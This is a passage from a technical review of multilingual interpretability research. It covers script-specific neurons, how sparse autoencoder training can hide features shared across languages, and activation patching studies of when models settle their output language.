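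Automatic transliteration may contribute to this. People who type Hindi in Latin letters don't follow the conventions of automatic transliteration, so a model may have seen few examples of these spellings. Chinese in Latin letters without tone marks is also ambiguous, because many different words are spelled alike.

The selection method could lower the overlap too. LAPE scores a unit's activity in each language relative to the others, and Verma and colleagues romanised all the languages together. Suppose the neuron from the earlier example is still active on 60% of Hindi tokens after romanisation, but its activity in two other languages rises from 3% to 30% of tokens because they are now in Latin letters as well. The normalised values become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy rises from 0.37 to 1.04. The neuron is no longer specific to Hindi, although its response to Hindi is unchanged.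 Romanising one language at a time would avoid this.

### Word order and language families

For comparison, Verma and colleagues shuffled the words in each sentence and searched for the units again. The overlap with the original units was about 0.6, and often above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the languages in Cyrillic. Some Latin-script languages had lower overlap, but mainly for SAE features. The units evidently don't depend much on word order.

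Shuffling keeps nearly all the same tokens, though, while romanisation replaces almost every one, so the difference between 0.25 and 0.6 isn't a direct comparison of script with grammar. Chinese, Japanese and Thai also don't put spaces between words, so a shuffle that splits text at spaces would leave them almost unchanged and raise their scores. This can't explain the high overlap for Korean and Russian, which do use spaces.

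A small set of language-specific units was found in both the original script and romanised text, and these units seem to contain more information about the languages themselves. Verma and colleagues trained probes on the units' average activations to predict facts in a linguistic database, such as a language's family, grammar and sound system, and tested each probe on languages it hadn't been trained on. The units found in both scripts gave the best predictions in both Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. Probes could identify language families from early layers onwards, but in Llama's SAE features the sound system became predictable mainly in the deepest layers.

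This is the best evidence in the study for units that track a language independently of its letters. However, a probe has few languages to learn from, and related languages share many traits, so a unit might predict the sound system only because it responds to another shared trait. Units that survived shuffling didn't have the same advantage, so surviving shuffling doesn't by itself make a unit informative about language.

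### When a better score means the wrong language

Verma and colleagues tested what the neurons do by replacing their activations while the model processed 100 sentences. They used the neurons' average activations on English text when the input was Hindi, and the averages on Hindi text when the input was English. They tested neurons found only with the native script separately from those found with both versions. The table gives perplexity after the replacement divided by normal perplexity.

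| Text | Neurons replaced | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | native script only | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |
| Hindi | both versions | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| English | native script only | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |
| English | both versions | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Verma and colleagues read the continuations behind the 0.31 ratio and found that the model had often switched from Hindi to fluent English. English is easier for this model to predict, so the drop in perplexity is not evidence of better Hindi. This explanation only works if perplexity was measured on text the model wrote itself, because a model about to switch to English would predict existing Hindi text less well.

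In Llama-3-8B, the same replacement gave a ratio of 7.74. Verma and colleagues attribute this to continuations that switched to other languages, such as Bengali. The ratio can therefore fall or rise depending on which wrong language the model switches to, so it is a poor measure of how well the model still handles Hindi. The continuations are better evidence, and they show that neurons found only with Devanagari text help keep the model writing in Hindi, at least when it starts from a Devanagari prompt.

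For the shuffling experiment, the team used a different ablation, setting neurons to zero. Zeroing the neurons that had survived shuffling multiplied Hindi perplexity by 2.79 in Llama-3.2-1B and 4.35 in Llama-3-8B. English perplexity rose by only 12% in the smaller model and fell slightly in the larger one. The Hindi continuations contained words that switched script partway through, such as "लockwood" for "Lockwood". Zeroing random neurons didn't cause this, so the neurons that survive shuffling seem to help the model write each word in a single script.

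Verma and colleagues explain these results in two conflicting ways. In the main text, they argue that generation depends most on neurons that are stable when the script or word order changes. In the appendix, they conclude that neurons independent of script are not causally important. The Llama results fit the appendix better, since replacing the neurons found with both versions changed perplexity by only about 5%. The Hindi result for Gemma, 2.23, fits neither explanation easily.

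Stability under shuffling and stability under romanisation are different properties, and treating them as the same causes part of the confusion. Shuffling doesn't change any letters, so a neuron can be stable under shuffling and still depend entirely on script. The evidence from mixed-script words suggests that many of these neurons do.

### What about the concept features?

Verma and colleagues conclude that models process different scripts "through disjoint latent spaces", but they compared only units chosen for being active in one or a few languages. Their comparison therefore doesn't show that a model has separate concepts for CAT in Devanagari and CAT in Latin letters. A CAT feature that is equally active in Hindi, English and Chinese would be excluded because its entropy is nearly the highest possible, as would most of the grammatical features that Brinkmann and colleagues found to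 be shared.

Suppose a Hindi sentence in Devanagari activates 100 features, 10 of which are language-specific. The romanised version also activates 100 features, including 80 of the same 90 general features and 10 different language-specific ones. The overlap is then zero among language-specific features, but 0.67 among all active features (80 shared out of 120 distinct). A study that measured only the language-specific overlap would miss the 80 features the two versions share.

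The results still matter for the additive hypothesis because they concern z_L. Much of what researchers have called a language direction may represent script, spelling or familiar word fragments. Subtracting the "Hindi" direction from an activation might therefore remove information about Devanagari but leave some of what marks the text as Hindi. Verma and colleagues accept that language-neutral components can exist alongside the script-specific neurons, which is compatible with a shared z_C.

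To test concept features, a researcher would have to select them without regard to language. They could compare Hindi sentences about cats with similar sentences about dogs, find the features that distinguish them, and check whether those features respond to both "बिल्ली" (cat) and its romanised form "billi", using other romanised words as a baseline. This would show whether the features are active in both scripts, but not whether the model uses them the same way in each.

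Activation patching could settle that. A researcher would prompt the model to translate the romanised word "kutta" (dog) into English, and replace the word's activation with the one for "बिल्ली" ("billi", cat). If the model then produced "cat" as often as it does after a patch from "billi", the two scripts' representations of CAT would be interchangeable for this task. If only the patch from "billi" worked, the representation would depend on the script. The test should use only words that the model translates correctly in both forms, since a failure could otherwise mean that the model can't translate the romanised spelling.

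Serbian would be a better choice than Hindi because its two alphabets correspond almost letter for letter. The researcher would also need to try the patch at several layers, since it might fail in the first few, where the model is still combining tokens into words, and succeed in the middle ones.

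## Can the choice of sparse autoencoder decide whether a feature looks shared?

Training an SAE favours some dictionaries over others for reasons that have little to do with how the model handles languages. A simple calculation shows that this preference can hide a concept the model shares across languages.

### Why sparsity can favour one feature per language

Suppose a model represents "cat" as the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, c for CAT and l for English:

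x = c + l

For "chat", a French vector takes the place of l, so this is the additive hypothesis in its strict form. One possible dictionary has a feature for each concept and a feature for each language, and it needs two active features to rebuild x:

x = 1·c + 1·l

Another dictionary has a feature for every pair of concept and language. Its direction for CAT-in-English is u = (c + l)/√2, where dividing by √2 makes the length 1. This dictionary needs only one active feature:

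x = √2·u

Both reconstructions are exact, so only the sparsity penalty separates them. The penalty is λ times the sum of the coefficients, which is 2λ for the separate features and √2λ, or about 1.41λ, for the pair. Training therefore favours the paired dictionary, even though the model keeps concept and language apart. (This assumes that every direction in the dictionary has length 1. Without some such limit, an SAE could escape the penalty by using longer directions and smaller coefficients.)

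An ordinary encoder can compute the paired feature:

f(x) = ReLU( √2 (c + l)·x − √2 )

If all the concept and language vectors are perpendicular, (c + l)·x is 2 for "cat", which gives f = √2. For "chat" or "dog" it is 1, which gives f = 0. The feature is therefore active only for CAT in English.

| | Separate features | Paired features |
|---|---|---|
| Active on "cat" | CAT, English | CAT-in-English |
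| Active on "chat" | CAT, French | CAT-in-French |
| Overlap (IoU) | 1/3 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty per word | 2λ | 1.41λ |
| Features needed for 1,000 concepts in 10 languages | 1,010 | 10,000 |

With the paired dictionary, a researcher would find no overlap between "cat" and "chat" and might conclude that the model is entangled.

A small dictionary, by contrast, favors separate features for concepts and languages. An SAE with 1,010 features can represent all 10,000 combinations with separate features, but only about a tenth of them with pair features such as CAT-in-English. An SAE with 5,000 features could hold all the separate features and have 3,990 left for pairs. Each pair feature lowers the training loss by about 0.59λ whenever its combination occurs, so pairs for the most common combinations help most. If the SAE's training text is mostly English, most of those combinations will be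 English. The CAT feature could then be active in French and Chinese but inactive in English, where CAT-in-English has replaced it.

A small dictionary can also make a partly entangled model look additive. If CAT-in-English has its own component, a dictionary too small to include that component will leave it in the reconstruction error, and the CAT feature will look cleanly shared.

The calculation is idealised, because real concept and language vectors needn't be perpendicular or equally long, and one activation usually represents several things at once. If an activation represents three concepts and one language, the penalty is 4λ with separate features and 3.41λ when one feature combines the language with one of the concepts, so the saving falls from 29% to 15%. The calculation shows only what an SAE might do, so experiments are needed to find out whether real SAEs behave this way.

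### Splitting and absorption in real dictionaries

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, used the same reasoning to explain an earlier finding by Anthropic. A dictionary of 512 features had one for the word "the" in mathematical prose, while a dictionary of 16,384 had separate ones for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. This is called feature splitting, and it could mean that the larger dictionary is closer to the model's own fine-grained features. Till suspected instead that the model has one feature for "the" and others for the topic, and that the SAE combines them so that fewer features are active. An SAE could combine a concept with a language in the same way, which is the CAT-in-English problem.

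Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested what larger SAEs add. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others mostly duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, and some of those had directions close to several of its features, as a combination of them would.

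Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that no dictionary size is right for every purpose and recommend trying several. They didn't study languages, but an SAE could combine CAT and French into one feature in the same way.

A related problem is absorption, in which a general feature isn't active on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature already represents the same information. In an example from *A is for Absorption* (2024), a feature for words that start with S isn't active on "short", because the feature for "short" already includes the "starts with S" direction. The same thing happened in the paper's toy model when one feature was active only if another was. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered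 each one perfectly.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives the expected penalty in such a hierarchy as

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Here p₁₁ is the probability that the general and specific features occur together, p₁₀ is the probability that the general feature occurs alone, and δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. More absorption always lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. In a range of real dictionaries that the review describes, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35 and was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries.

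Concepts that come up mostly in one language form this kind of hierarchy. The King Sejong feature that Andrylie and colleagues found activates almost only on Korean text, so it could absorb part of the Korean direction. A general Korean feature might then not activate on the words that activate the King Sejong feature.

The number of features active at once matters too. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) built a toy model with 50 known features, on average 11 of them active. An SAE with the same average learned all 50 exactly. When the SAE had too few active features, each of its features mixed in parts of others that tended to occur with it. When it had too many, some features were mixed but many were still correct. A language and its common topics tend to occur together, so an SAE with too few active features could mix the two.

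SAEs also differ by chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. When SAEs with 131,000 features were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were common to the different runs. SAEs that keep the K largest activations were less consistent across runs than SAEs trained with the penalty used above.

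This instability does limited damage because the features that recur across runs matter most. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that these stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features mostly respond to rare surface forms and have little effect individually, but a group of them can span the same few dimensions in every run, even though each run divides those dimensions differently. Features tied to one language's spelling may well be unstable, in which case a count of language-specific features would vary more between runs than a count of shared ones.

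### Training a dictionary to find shared features

If the training objective can hide sharing, a different objective might reveal it. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) compared an ordinary SAE with one trained to give similar features for the same maths problem in different languages. They had five models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-3-mini) work through 250 school maths problems step by step in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202.

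Their geometry-invariant SAE adds a second term to the reconstruction loss:

L = L_recon − w · meanᵢ log( Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ) )

Here sᵢⱼ measures how similar the active features are at tokens i and j. The upper sum covers other tokens from the same problem, and the lower sum covers all other tokens in the batch. The loss falls when tokens from one problem have similar features and tokens from different problems don't. Two tokens from the same problem count as a match even if they are in the same language, so the term encourages sharing across languages without requiring it.

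To test whether the shared features were interchangeable, Bogdanov and Huang took the features active in both languages and replaced their values in one language with those from the other. They left everything else unchanged, including the reconstruction error. They measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed (the KL divergence) and divided by the number of features replaced. A low value means the swap changed the predictions little per feature.

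The table shows the seven layers they chose as representative for their control tests. Sharing is the percentage of the 128 active features that two languages have in common, and disruption is in thousandths.

| Model and layer | Sharing, ordinary SAE | Sharing, geometry-invariant SAE | Disruption, ordinary SAE | Disruption, geometry-invariant SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 24 | 40.2% | 59.4% | 8.1 | 2.6 |
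| Qwen3-4B, 29 | 29.7% | 55.7% | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 17 | 6.1% | 9.2% | 14.4 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 25 | 5.1% | 14.9% | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 21 | 89.6% | 91.6% | 8.8 | 16.4 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3 | 10.6% | 10.0% | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Phi-3-mini, 15 | 13.5% | 28.4% | 3.4 | 19.5 |

In each row, the model stays the same and only the dictionary changes. This change doubled the measured sharing in Phi's layer 15. So the choice of SAE can affect how shared features look in a real model as well as in an idealised one.

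More similarity didn't reliably mean less disruption. The geometry-invariant SAE made the overall pattern of features more alike across languages at nearly all of the 78 layers tested, but it reduced disruption at only 39: all 25 in Qwen, 7 of 17 in Llama, 7 of 20 in Phi and none of the 16 in Gemma. Bogdanov and Huang conclude that geometric similarity can't replace a test of interchangeability.

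That conclusion is a sound warning, but the evidence for it is weaker than the counts suggest. Bogdanov and Huang trained the SAEs on rescaled activations but ran the main swaps on unscaled ones. When they repeated the swaps with rescaled activations, a different SAE did better at Llama's layer 17 and at both Phi layers in the table. The Qwen results held, but the repeat produced no usable result for Gemma. They had also chosen the weight w on a Qwen layer, partly because that value reduced disruption there, which may have favoured Qwen.

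The roughly 90% sharing in Gemma is also hard to interpret. With its ordinary SAE, features overlap about as much between different problems, and at layer 21 a swap from a different problem was slightly less disruptive than one from the same problem. Most of the shared features therefore can't be specific to the problem. But some do depend on the content, because the same-problem swap was less disruptive in most of the other control tests.

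Bogdanov and Huang also looked at what the most consistently shared features respond to. They describe nine, from four of the models:

- Six are active on punctuation around the final answer, such as the full stop after "the answer should be 29" or a colon in Chinese.
- One is active on the word that introduces the answer, such as "ist" in German or "es" in Spanish.
- Two are active where a reasoning step or a new format begins, as in "First, let's find".

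None of the nine features represents a quantity or an arithmetic operation. The search favoured answer markers because it looked for features active at the last token before the formal answer. Still, these features show how high overlap can arise from the shared layout of a solution, even if the model does the arithmetic differently in each language.

### Do feature labels hold in other languages?

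Most researchers rely on short labels to interpret features, rather than inspecting thousands of them by hand. Another language model writes each label after reading the texts that activate the feature most. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether a feature labelled with a concept responds to that concept in other languages and scripts.

Karne took 300 professionally translated sentences from news, children's books and travel guides, and prepared each in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Each version also had a paraphrase, checked by native speakers, and an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison. Using Serbian avoids the artificial spellings in Verma and colleagues' romanised text.

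The main model was Gemma-3-27B, with public SAEs of 16,384 features and about 10 to 20 active at a time. Karne compared the features active at the last token of each sentence:

| What differs between the two texts | Average overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English) | 0.63 |
| Language and wording (Serbian and Russian, both Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
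| Everything, including meaning (English and an unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

The last token will usually be a full stop in all of these texts, including the unrelated sentences, so punctuation can't explain the gap between 0.13 and 0.39. The score of 0.73 also shows that two scripts can activate mostly the same features when a study counts all features, not just the language-specific ones.

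Karne repeated the comparison with 262,000 features instead of 16,384. The order of the conditions and the pattern across layers stayed nearly the same, but every overlap was lower. The calculation above would explain this drop if wider dictionaries split features by language, though Karne attributes it to sparser activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, with a different kind of SAE, the order was again similar, but the overlap between scripts averaged 0.48. The ranking seems fairly robust to the choice of SAE, much more so than the size of any single overlap.

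To test the labels, Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content rather than spelling or grammar. If such a label is right, the feature should also be active on the Serbian versions. The table shows how often these features were inactive on the Serbian versions.

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
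|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features were active on 93% of the English paraphrases but only 65% of the sentences in Serbian Cyrillic. One feature labelled "mice" was inactive on a Cyrillic sentence about diabetic mice, although it was active on the same sentence in Latin letters. The features were still active far more often on Serbian than on unrelated sentences, where they were active at most a quarter of the time.

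The measured gap between English and Serbian is probably larger than the real one, because Karne chose features that were already active on the English and Russian versions. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, since neither was used to select features. Cyrillic had about as many misses as Latin at layer 16, but 35% more at layer 53. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms a model has seen most. Russian accounts for about 6–7% of web pages and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and most Serbian text online is in Latin letters.

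Some of the misses come from faulty labels. Karne inspected 60 misses and judged that 92% of the labels described the feature's most activating texts at least partly. But the labelled concept was present, even partly, in only 58% of the sentences the features missed. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" missed a sentence about negotiations over prisoners' demands. In such cases, the feature had responded to something in English and Russian that the label didn't mention, so its failure to activate in Serbian is weak evidence about the labelled concept.

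The model may have recognised a concept even when the feature labelled for it was inactive. Another feature may have been active instead, as Karne acknowledges, and absorption would produce exactly this pattern. The miss rates therefore measure how far to trust a feature's label, but they can't show how much of a concept the model shares across languages.

### Making the result depend less on the dictionary

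A study can measure overlap using several dictionary widths and numbers of active features. If the measured overlap between two languages falls as the dictionary grows, feature splitting is a possible cause. Training each SAE more than once would show which shared features recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest comparing the dimensions that groups of features span, as well as matching features one by one. The SAE's training text should also cover all the languages being compared.

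The directions of the features can reveal sharing that a count of active features misses. In the idealised paired dictionary, the step from CAT-in-French to CAT-in-English is the same as the step from DOG-in-French to DOG-in-English:

u(CAT, English) − u(CAT, French) = (l_English − l_French)/√2 = u(DOG, English) − u(DOG, French)

CAT-in-English and CAT-in-French also have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both contain c. Their IoU is zero, but their directions still show that the model adds a language to a concept. In an entangled model, the difference between the English and French directions would generally vary from one concept to the next.

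A second SAE trained on the directions, like the one Leask and colleagues used, could search for this structure automatically. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains both SAEs together and penalizes any feature that the second one can easily rebuild from a small set of parts. The 10,000 paired features would incur this penalty, since 1,010 directions are enough to rebuild them all. A natural next test is whether the penalty separates concepts from languages in a real model.

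An SAE's overlap score should also be compared with that of a random, untrained dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that simple baselines could match fully trained SAEs on the measures it used. A sentence and its translation often have similar activations, so even random directions might respond to both. If a random dictionary with the same number of active features gives the same overlap, the score reflects that general similarity rather than anything the SAE learned.

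None of these checks shows which representation the model uses. In the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 post, its authors argue that an SAE trained on one layer can't settle this, because a model needn't use the sparsest representation. Concept and language might be separable at one layer while later layers respond only to the combination. One commenter replied that the difference hardly matters, since features for "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red. That may be enough to find out whether a model represents redness, but a study of sharing has to determine whether there is one feature or several.

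Interventions can help settle the question, particularly those that replace a whole activation, as Dumas and colleagues did. Whole-activation replacements don't depend on a dictionary, and they include whatever an SAE leaves in its reconstruction error, which could contain part of the language signal. For the "mice" feature, the previous section's patching test between Serbian's two scripts would show whether their representations of MOUSE are interchangeable, whether or not the SAE has a single feature for it.

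## When does the model settle which language it will write in?

Dumas and colleagues found by patching that when Llama 2 7B translates a single word, the last token of the prompt encodes the output language a few layers before it encodes the concept. Shenbin Qian and Yves Scherrer (2026) tested whole sentences in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They patched full activations and then tried to reproduce the effects with SAE features, so their results also show whether the two methods agree.

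### Patching a good translation into a bad one

Most of the sentences come from FLORES+, whose test set has the same 1,012 sentences in many languages. Qian and Scherrer looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, judging the translations with an automatic quality score, xCOMET-XL. For example, Gemma 3 4B might translate the Hindi version of a sentence into good English but fail on the Kashmiri version. Only the languages differ between the two runs.

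Each prompt contains five example translations and the sentence to translate, and ends with the name of the output language and a colon. Qian and Scherrer saved the residual stream at that colon in the good run and wrote it over the same position in the bad run, one layer at a time. They patched only while the model generated the first token of its translation. The model generated the rest without further patching, although later tokens could still attend to the patched colon.

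In seven of the 22 pairs of directions compared, both runs have the same output language, as with Kashmiri to English and Hindi to English, so the patch can only improve the translation, not change its language. In the other 15, the output languages differ, as with English to Nynorsk (one of the two written standards of Norwegian) and English to Swedish, so the patch could switch the bad run to the good run's language.

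A successful patch is ambiguous, because the good run's activation may contain the sentence's content, the output language, or just a general signal for translating well. Qian and Scherrer therefore compared four donors:

| Donor | What the patch does | Content it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | replaces the activation with the good run's, for the same sentence | the right sentence |
| Shuffled | replaces it with the good run's, for another sentence | the wrong sentence |
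| Mean | replaces it with the average over all the good runs, rescaled to normal length | no particular sentence |
| Mean difference | adds the average good activation minus the average bad one | none |

The last donor brings no content because both averages cover the same sentences. On the additive hypothesis, the average content z̄_C cancels out:

(z̄_C + z_good) − (z̄_C + z_bad) = z_good − z_bad

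Here z_good and z_bad stand for the two runs' output languages, plus anything else that all the good runs or all the bad runs share. If a layer's activation contains the output language but not yet the content, all four donors should work equally well. Once it contains the content too, the matched donor should do better than the others, and the shuffled donor may do harm.

### English, then content, then other languages

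In six pairs, the output language was English in the good run but not in the bad run. Qian and Scherrer measured how closely the patched output matched the correct English translation, using chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 based mainly on shared sequences of letters. In Gemma 3 4B, patching before layer 15 had almost no effect. With every donor, the chrF++ gain was 6–8 points at layer 15 and 28–32 points at layer 16. The matched and shuffled donors differed by only 0.02 points at layer 16. Depending on the pair, 68–94% of the outputs were in English.

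Even an activation from the wrong sentence helped because later layers could still take the content from the rest of the prompt, as in the word-translation experiments.

The effects of the two donors diverged one layer later, at layer 17. In the seven pairs with the same output language, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.79 points there, while the shuffled donor made it worse by 2.35. At layer 16 the gap between them was only 0.43 points. The improvement is small, but the experiment patched only one vector, and the output was already in the right language.

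Qian and Scherrer repeated the test with Belebele, a set of reading passages with multiple-choice questions. They chose questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it levelled off at about 25%, which is chance for four options. They take the agreement between two different tasks as evidence that the layer is a property of the model. However, the answer to a Belebele question is a single letter from A to D, so the patch may have transferred only the letter. The letter also isn't specific to any language, so this test can't confirm that English comes first.

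When the good run's output language wasn't English, most patches changed the language only from layers 22–24, and they did so less often. At most, 44% of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese and 42% from Khmer to Hindi, but only 12% from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. A logit-lens check gave a similar result. When Gemma translated from English into Russian, Cyrillic tokens had a probability of 5–10% up to layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33.

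Two groups of results complicate the idea that the switch happens only at layer 24 for other languages. Qian and Scherrer describe the early switch as covering English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script, and in one of their pairs the good run's output was in German. The other exception was Kashmiri. Gemma translates into Kashmiri so badly that almost any other language can override it, and in all four Kashmiri pairs the good run's language, such as Russian or Ukrainian, did so at layer 17. The colon therefore probably contains some information about these languages by layer 17, but not enough to displace a language the model writes better than Kashmiri.

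### Is English a default?

Qian and Scherrer call the English signal at layers 15–16 a default, but patching alone shows only that the model settles on English earlier than on most other languages. If every run contained the same English signal at that point, swapping the good and bad activations would change nothing. The patch works because a run with English as its output language contains something the other run lacks.

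The evidence that the model defaults to English comes from the logit lens. While Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words such as articles rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. But the source sentence was in English, so the lens could be detecting words the model was about to copy from that sentence. Translating from Hindi into Nynorsk would rule this out. Wendler and Veselovsky did find English words when the prompts contained no English, which makes a default to English more plausible.

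### The same order in two other models

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between close languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Belebele accuracy, matched donor | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Belebele accuracy, shuffled donor | 27% | 25% | 23% |

Content became available one layer after the switch to English in all three models. The boundary is less distinct in Llama because the switch built up gradually over layers 10–13. The matched donor was also better than the shuffled one at layer 13, by 0.74 points out of a total gain of 46.6, so a little content may arrive with the language.

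The onsets in the "close languages" row come from only two pairs, Nynorsk and Swedish, and Ukrainian and Russian. They may not apply to a choice between more distant languages, such as French and Chinese. All three models are base models, which haven't had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Every translation prompt also names the output language just before the colon, whereas in a chat the model usually has to infer it from the user's message.

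### What the sparse features missed

Qian and Scherrer then tried to find SAE features that carry the switch to English. They used Gemma Scope 2, a public set of SAEs for Gemma 3, in a version with 262,000 features. For each pair they took the difference r between the average good and bad activations and measured how much of it the top k features could rebuild:

R² = 1 − min ‖r − Σ β_f d_f‖² / ‖r‖²

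Here d_f is the direction of feature f, and the weights β_f can take whatever values fit best. The score is 1 if the features rebuild r exactly and 0 if they are all at right angles to it. With 50 features, the score was 0.80 at layer 13, 0.48 at layer 15, 0.54 at layer 16 and 0.76 at layer 17. The features described the difference worst at the layers where patching it switched the output to English. Doubling the number of features raised the score at layer 15 to only 0.54.

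Qian and Scherrer selected three to seven features per layer and checked by hand that they responded to the right languages. They then removed the features for the bad run's language, added those for English, or did both. The share of English outputs stayed at 0–5%, the same as without any intervention, while the matched, mean and mean-difference donors raised it to 76–97%. Using up to 100 features, quadrupling the strength, or switching to a dictionary of 16,000 features made no difference.

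The English signal could be spread thinly over hundreds of features, or it could be partly in the SAE's reconstruction error. The error's length was 4–10% of the activation's, and the difference between two output languages may also be small. For example, if an activation has a length of 100 and changing the language moves it by 15, an error of length 10 could contain much of that change. So the failure shows only that this dictionary and this way of choosing features didn't find a sparse English feature that works. The model may still have one.

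The close languages gave the opposite result. At layers 24–25, 50 features rebuilt 91–95% of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish, and between Ukrainian and Russian. But adding or removing those features didn't change the output language. Even patching in the full matched activation changed it in only 6–7% of outputs, compared with 0–3% without a patch. Patches towards English at the same layer still changed it in 76–97% of outputs. Qian and Scherrer conclude that a signal can be easy to describe with sparse features but have no effect at the last token, or have an effect there but be hard to describe with sparse features.

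The features may still affect the choice between Nynorsk and Swedish. Qian and Scherrer patched one position at one layer, and they point out that other tokens could carry the signal or that overriding it could require changes at several layers. Their patch also directly affected only the first output token. Starting with "The" commits a translation to English, but "Den" can begin a sentence in both Norwegian and Swedish. After "Den", the five Nynorsk examples in the prompt would easily pull the model back to Nynorsk. Patching every token as the model writes it would be a fairer test for close languages.

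SAE features were more useful for finding the layer where the content appears. Qian and Scherrer divided the features in each good activation into those active in at least 90% of a pair's sentences and those specific to a few sentences, then removed the latter before patching. Compared with patching the full matched activation, this improved the result by 4.60 points at layer 16 but worsened it by 3.58 points at layer 17 and 18.48 points at layer 28. Removing an equal amount of randomly chosen features did more damage, so the effect isn't just due to deleting part of the activation. Sentence-specific features therefore start to help at layer 17, where the matched donor first separated from the shuffled one.

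These analyses mostly failed to carry over to the other models, because the available SAEs reconstruct those models' activations at the last token much less accurately. Reconstruction scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.90–0.96 for Gemma, 0.45–0.73 for Qwen and 0.26–0.55 for Llama. Sparse features again failed to switch Qwen to English, but this is weak evidence because the reconstruction misses so much. Qian and Scherrer didn't report the test for Llama.

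### Facts seem to follow a different order

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, patched the last token of prompts such as "The capital of France is". Such a prompt gives a subject (France) and a relation (capital of), and the model has to supply the object (Paris). The researchers studied two decoder-only models, XGLM and EuroLLM-9B, and mT5, which has a separate encoder to read the prompt. They used only facts the model completed correctly, and in cross-language tests they always patched from an English prompt into one in another language.

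The first of these tests kept the subject and changed the relation. For example, the source could be "France's capital is" and the target "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is). If the last token contains the relation at an earlier layer than the output language, some layer should produce "París", the source's answer in Spanish. If it contains the output language first, some layer should produce "French", the target's answer in English.

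The second test kept the relation and changed the subject. It used the same source, with the target "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is). If the model outputs "Berlin", the English spelling, the token contained the language but not yet the answer. If it outputs "París", the token contained the answer but not the language. The table shows how often patching EuroLLM produced each result.

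| Language of the target prompt | Relation before language | Language before relation | Language before answer | Answer before language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 41.7% | 2.8% | 34.2% | 5.0% |
| Russian | 61.7% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.6% |
| Arabic | 52.8% | 0.8% | 65.7% | 4.5% |
| Korean | 71.4% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 0.1% |
| Vietnamese | 3.9% | 8.0% | 16.1% | 0.5% |

In EuroLLM, the order is clearly relation, language, answer, except in Vietnamese, which its training text didn't cover. XGLM mostly showed the same order, though less strongly. Fierro and colleagues interpret the last token as containing a function, such as "find the capital and give it in English", which later layers apply to the subject elsewhere in the prompt. A function built from an English prompt works on a Spanish or Korean subject, so the subject's representation can't be tied closely to its language.

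In mT5, the relation and the language reached the last token at about the same layers, and patching rarely separated them. Fierro and colleagues suggest that this is because every layer of mT5's decoder, which generates the output, has access to the encoder's finished representations. In the other models, the representations of earlier tokens develop from layer to layer, so the last token can't use information from them until it has formed. The order in which the relation and the language reach the last token may therefore depend partly on the architecture.

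### Task, position or method?

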